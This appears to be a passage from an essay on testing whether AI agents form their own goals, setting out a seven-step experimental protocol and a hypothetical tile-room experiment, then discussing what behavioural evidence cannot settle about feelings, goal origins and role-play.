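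2. Put the agent in a world that was absent from its training. Experimenters should generate the objects and physical rules after the model's training has ended, and give nothing a suggestive name such as "Spire".

3. Record goals before the agent pursues them. Liu and colleagues note that someone who keeps pushing an object may be experimenting, carrying out a solution or acting on a false belief. The agent should write down what it is about to attempt and what would count as failure. Because this request may itself prompt the agent to invent a goal, half the agents should not receive it, and experimenters should check whether the two groups behave differently.

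4. Reward another activity. If the agent carries on with its own, change the world so that its usual actions no longer achieve the recorded aim but other actions do. An agent with only a habit will repeat the old actions, while an agent pursuing the aim should look for new ones.

5. Compare the aim with what the training text predicts. Before the run, other language models and some people read a description of the world and predict what an agent will do there. If they give an aim probability $p$, its surprise is $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 2 bits for a probability of one in four and about 10 for one in a thousand. Surprise isn't enough by itself, since a random number generator can choose a surprising aim. The predictors should also know about experiments like this one, because a model may have read about them and may set itself a goal because the situation seems to call for it.

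6. Remove the supposed cause. Cloos and colleagues did this for skills by deleting notes from their agents' files. Their simulator can also save and resume both the world and the agent, so experimenters could return to the moment before a goal appeared and leave out the event that seems to have caused it.

7. Have judges assess the results without knowing which came from people. Human controls should use the same commands and text descriptions as the agents, and an editor should put everyone's notes into one style. If a language model does some of the rating, people should check a sample. Liu and colleagues did this when a model labelled the moments at which players understood a mechanism, and they judged 97 of 100 labels correct.

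The fourth step distinguishes this protocol from a test of play, because a very playful agent could still drop its goals when something else brings a reward.

### One experiment and its possible outcomes

Suppose forty copies of a model and forty people each spend thirty hours in a simulated room with sixty unnamed tiles. Each tile blinks at a rate that depends on its neighbours. In its sixth hour, copy 17 sees two neighbouring tiles start to blink in unison and then go dark permanently. It writes that it will try to arrange the tiles so that no more go dark, and that it will count another dark tile as failure. The predictors had given this aim a probability of 1 in 500, or about 9 bits of surprise. In the twelfth hour, a notice appears offering a point for each tile the agent carries to the east wall, but it doesn't tell the agent to collect points.

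Copy 17 may carry every tile to the wall and never return to the blinking. It would then have adopted an aim that nobody specified, as the agent that went bowling on the island did, but given it up for the points. If thirty of the forty people also give up what they were doing for the points, the test is too strict to separate people from machines. Copy 17 may instead go back to its tiles when the offer ends, as someone with a garden returns to it after work.

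If copy 17 ignores the points, the experimenters change the blinking rule so that its old arrangement now makes tiles go dark. If it rebuilds the old arrangement anyway, the recorded aim is a poor explanation of its behavior, and the result looks more like CoinRun, where the agent kept running right after the coin had moved.

Suppose instead that it works out a new arrangement that keeps the remaining tiles blinking. This is good evidence that it is pursuing the aim it recorded. To find out where the aim came from, the experimenters return to the saved state just before the two tiles went dark, then run the agent twenty times with that event and twenty times without it. If the same aim appears in 14 of the runs with the event and 1 of the runs without it, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and seeing the tiles go dark probably caused the aim. If it appears in 13 and 12,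 the agent was likely to adopt the aim anyway, and its training or something else in the room explains the aim better than the event does. If nearly every run ends with a different lasting aim, chance determines the aim, much as it determined the music program's favourite.

The 14 and 1 result would trouble Dreyfus most, especially if the new goal changed how copy 17 treated other things. The experimenters could test this by adding several new objects to the room. If copy 17 first checks how each one affects the blinking, and its saved earlier version does not, the goal has changed which differences matter to it. Dreyfus said this happens to people when something meets a need they hadn't been able to specify.

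A defender of Watanabe could reply that training gave the model a general objective, perhaps to find and complete a project, and that the tiles are only a means to it. That may be right, but the defender must then predict what copy 17 will do when the tiles stop serving that objective. For example, if the objective is to complete a project, the agent should stop working on the tiles once it finds an arrangement that keeps them blinking forever.

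The same run could also provide evidence that a system can frame a new problem. Suppose copy 17 generates the question of which arrangements of any number of tiles can never go dark, defines what would count as an answer, and introduces a term for the patterns that matter. As with research ideas, experimenters could mix its question with those of the human participants and see which ones mathematicians choose to work on. It would still take years to learn whether the question was important, just as it would take years to judge a game invented to meet Hassabis's request for one as deep as Go.

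### What behaviour can't settle

Some people count a goal as an agent's own only if the agent feels satisfied when it succeeds and hurt when it fails. The protocol can show that copy 17 gives up points to keep tiles blinking, but it can't show that copy 17 feels anything, because two systems could behave identically while only one of them had feelings. Giving copy 17 more hours in the room wouldn't settle this, and neither would asking it, because it learned to talk about feelings from people who have them.

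Some people use "self-set goal" to mean a goal with no source outside the agent. A behavioural test can trace a goal to an event, a prompt or a pattern in the training text, but it can't show that a goal has no outside cause, because the experimenters may have missed one. Human goals probably wouldn't meet this definition either.

Experimenters also can't identify a goal exactly from behaviour. Copy 17 may want no tile to go dark, or to avoid repeating what it saw in the sixth hour, or to keep its written commitment. Experimenters can separate these goals by creating situations where they would lead to different behaviour, such as by deleting the commitment and seeing whether the agent continues. But they can run only a finite number of tests, and another goal will always fit all the results so far and differ only in a situation they haven't tried.

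Role-playing raises a similar difficulty. If copy 17 is playing a character who cares about tiles, a large enough reward or a direct request to stop may end the performance. If nothing ends it, even when the agent has no audience and must give up everything else it could have, researchers have no further way to tell the role from a goal by behaviour. They could look inside the network for signs that it represents a character separately from itself, but this would not be a behavioural test, and they would first have to know what such signs look like.

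Whether a goal is the agent's own, in the sense that the agent deserves credit or blame for it, is a different kind of question. Kelly and his critics could agree on everything copy 17 did and what caused it, yet still disagree about whether anyone should hold it responsible.
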